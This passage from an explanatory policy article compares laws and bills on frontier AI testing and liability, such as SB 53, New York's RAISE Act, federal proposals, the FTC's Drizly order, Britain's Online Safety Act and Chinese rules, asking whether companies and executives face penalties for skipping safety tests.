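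In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury clause, which he said opponents had misrepresented, and left only civil penalties. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped a planned new regulator, after criticism from Anthropic among others. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it focused on a model's size and cost and not on whether people used the model in risky settings.

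A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which penalises only companies. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation. A company can also owe a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

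SB 53 reaches testing in a limited way. A company that publishes a promise to run a test and then skips it breaks the law, even if nobody gets hurt, but the law does not list compulsory tests. A company can therefore get around it by promising less. The $1m penalty is also small compared with the $150m that the company in the worked example gained by skipping a test.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and can owe up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its maximum penalties were ten times as high. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes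 that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state punishes the executive who approves a release.

### Compulsory tests and easier lawsuits

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, is the federal bill that deals most directly with testing. Developers would have to submit systems above a computing-power threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testers would assess the risk of losing control of a model or of an enemy turning it into a weapon. They would also look for damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, all of which is much harder to test for than hacking.

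The penalty is $1m a day. A company that ignored the law for two months, about the time OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, would owe roughly $60m, less than the $150m gain in the worked example. The fine would work better if it rose with the company's revenue, or if a court could also order the company to withdraw the model.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the wider economy. A slow government test could hold up a useful model. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame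 and colleagues, 2026).

Other bills rely on lawsuits. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would remove one of OpenAI's main defences, that ChatGPT is not a product. The act would also let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, so a skipped test would matter only if the plaintiff could connect it to an injury.

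Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The hospital in the Monday example is a third party, since it was attacked with a model it may never have used. On the day Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Both proposals could get further if Democrats take control of Congress.

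Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025 (Bill Sponsor's *S. 3062* (2025)). It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and create new crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The bill also covers companies that recklessly disregard that risk. The criminal penalty is a fine of up to $100,000, with no prison term. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the bill's age checks, which would affect every user's privacy.

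### The duty of care and Anthropic's bill

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader duty. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), an early account, described a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role in enforcement. If the duty covered only *known* risks, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

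Three days later the negotiators were considering a version that partly fixed this. Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*), and the commerce secretary could ask for proof (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A company that had barely tested its model would have little to send. The government could also block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A blocked release would probably hurt a company competing with its rivals more than most fines would.

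The draft would not punish executives directly, but if the government asked for proof, those who lied could be prosecuted under an existing law. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years. An executive who knowingly sent the commerce secretary false test results would risk that sentence. The law is less of a threat to executives who mislead the public, because it covers only statements on matters within the federal government's jurisdiction.

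States mainly object that the draft would override their AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could end SB 53's penalties for broken promises and its protection for staff who report dangers, before anyone knew whether the federal replacement worked.

Anthropic has written its own bill. It covers only dangers that put 50 lives or $1bn at stake, and in effect makes the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The threshold is not unusually lenient, since California uses a similar one to define a catastrophic risk, but it would exclude a cyberattack that cost one hospital $500m. Little would happen, too, if the commerce secretary preferred not to act. Hawley complained at the September hearing that AI companies "want to write all the regulations", LaCasse reported.

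### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It sets out voluntary testing and says companies should put in place "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", but the executives accepted no penalty for breaking it. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the next day that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

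The accord could still have legal consequences, because the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. Ohm told the hearing that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be used against AI companies, and some of the experts Johnson interviewed would apply it to hacking by agents. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can get an order that carries penalties if broken, and it can name the chief executive in that order.

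### An order that follows the executive

The FTC did this to James Cory Rellas, who ran Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million of its customers. Drizly had known about security problems since an incident two years earlier, and the FTC blamed Rellas for not hiring a senior executive to take charge of security.

The order, which became final in January 2023, binds Rellas for ten years, even if he leaves Drizly. If he becomes majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security at another business with data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. The order did not fine him, but breaking it could cost more than $50,000 for each violation.

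One of the four commissioners, Christine Wilson, objected to naming Rellas. She thought a chief executive has to divide limited attention among many problems, and that the FTC was replacing the company's judgement about priorities with its own.

A similar order could require an AI executive to run a testing programme wherever she worked next. It would specify exactly what she had to do, and her present company could not do it for her at the next one. But the order would bind her only after a first failure, and the FTC took more than two years to conclude the Drizly case.

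### British managers and Chinese fines

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, managers can go to prison in two situations. First, Ofcom, the media regulator, can demand information from a company and make it name a senior manager who is responsible for the reply. If the company then lies, for instance, that manager also commits an offence unless she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Second, a company commits a crime if it disobeys certain Ofcom orders to fix a failure in children's safety. An officer is guilty too if she agreed to the disobedience or it happened because of her neglect. The maximum sentence in both situations is two years.

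Parliament designed the Act for social media and search engines, and it does not make companies test frontier models before release. But the second offence would suit testing well. The regulator would first decide what was missing and order the company to fix it, and an executive would commit a crime only if she then let the company ignore the order. She would not risk prison over a difficult judgement about what counts as adequate testing. However, an AI company might release several models before the regulator finished its investigation, and foreign companies may refuse to cooperate. When Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 in 2025 for ignoring its requests, 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

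China fines individuals more routinely. In 2022 its internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026bn yuan (about $1.2bn) for breaking data laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1m yuan each (about $150,000). That was the legal maximum for an individual, but trivial for the founder of a company that size. The data protection law also lets regulators temporarily ban responsible managers from senior jobs, which would presumably have mattered more to Cheng.

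China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer to the same data laws for penalties, and they require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. A 2024 technical standard explains how to test these chatbots. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer.

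China already combines compulsory tests with fines on individuals. However, many of the test questions check whether a chatbot will produce politically forbidden content, and a model could pass them all and still be very good at hacking. Chinese executives may also fear official displeasure more than any fine, so it would be hard to tell how much the fines affect testing.

### The rules compared

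| Rule | Who is liable | For what, and with what fault | Penalty | Must harm come first? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers: lacking reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack | Damages and criminal penalties, including prison according to Murphy | Yes, or an attempted hack | Announced, not law |
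| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Individuals and companies | Developing forbidden AI | Up to 20 years in prison | No | Introduced, not law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers | Releasing a powerful model without the government's tests | $1m a day | No | Introduced, not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Harm from a defective AI product, including through negligence | Damages | Yes | Introduced, not law |
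| GUARD Act | Mainly companies | Knowingly or recklessly offering minors sexual chatbots | Fine of up to $100,000 | No | Introduced, not law |
| Senate duty of care | Companies | Failing to take reasonable precautions | Government can block the model | No | Draft |
| Anthropic's bill | Developers | Endangering 50 lives or $1bn | Commerce Department can stop the model | No | Draft |
| White House accord | Nobody | Breaking voluntary commitments | None | No | Signed |
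| SB 1047, first drafts | The officer who signs | Knowingly signing a false certificate | Up to four years in prison | No | Clause removed, bill vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Large developers | Breaking their own framework, or failing to report | Up to $1m per violation | No | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1m, then $3m | No | In force from January 2027 |
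| Online Safety Act, UK | Senior managers and officers | Failing to prevent false replies, or neglect that leads to disobeying an order | Up to two years in prison | No | In force |
| Chinese data laws | Managers directly responsible | Serious breaches by the company | Up to 1m yuan and a ban from senior jobs | No | In force |
| FTC order on Drizly | James Cory Rellas | Not running a security programme at his next company | Over $50,000 per violation | No, for later violations | Binding until 2033 |

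Most of these rules apply even if no harm has occurred, the feature that mattered most in the worked example. But only China's rules and the abandoned drafts of SB 1047 combine a personal penalty with duties that cover testing.

Congress could add another rule for executives without creating a new crime. If the AI Risk Evaluation Act required a named executive to sign what the company told the Department of Energy about its model, she could go to prison under existing law for lying. The department would also run its own tests, so an honest report of weak company tests would not be enough. It would need enough skilled testers to finish in the few weeks before a release, and it would be competing with the companies to hire them.
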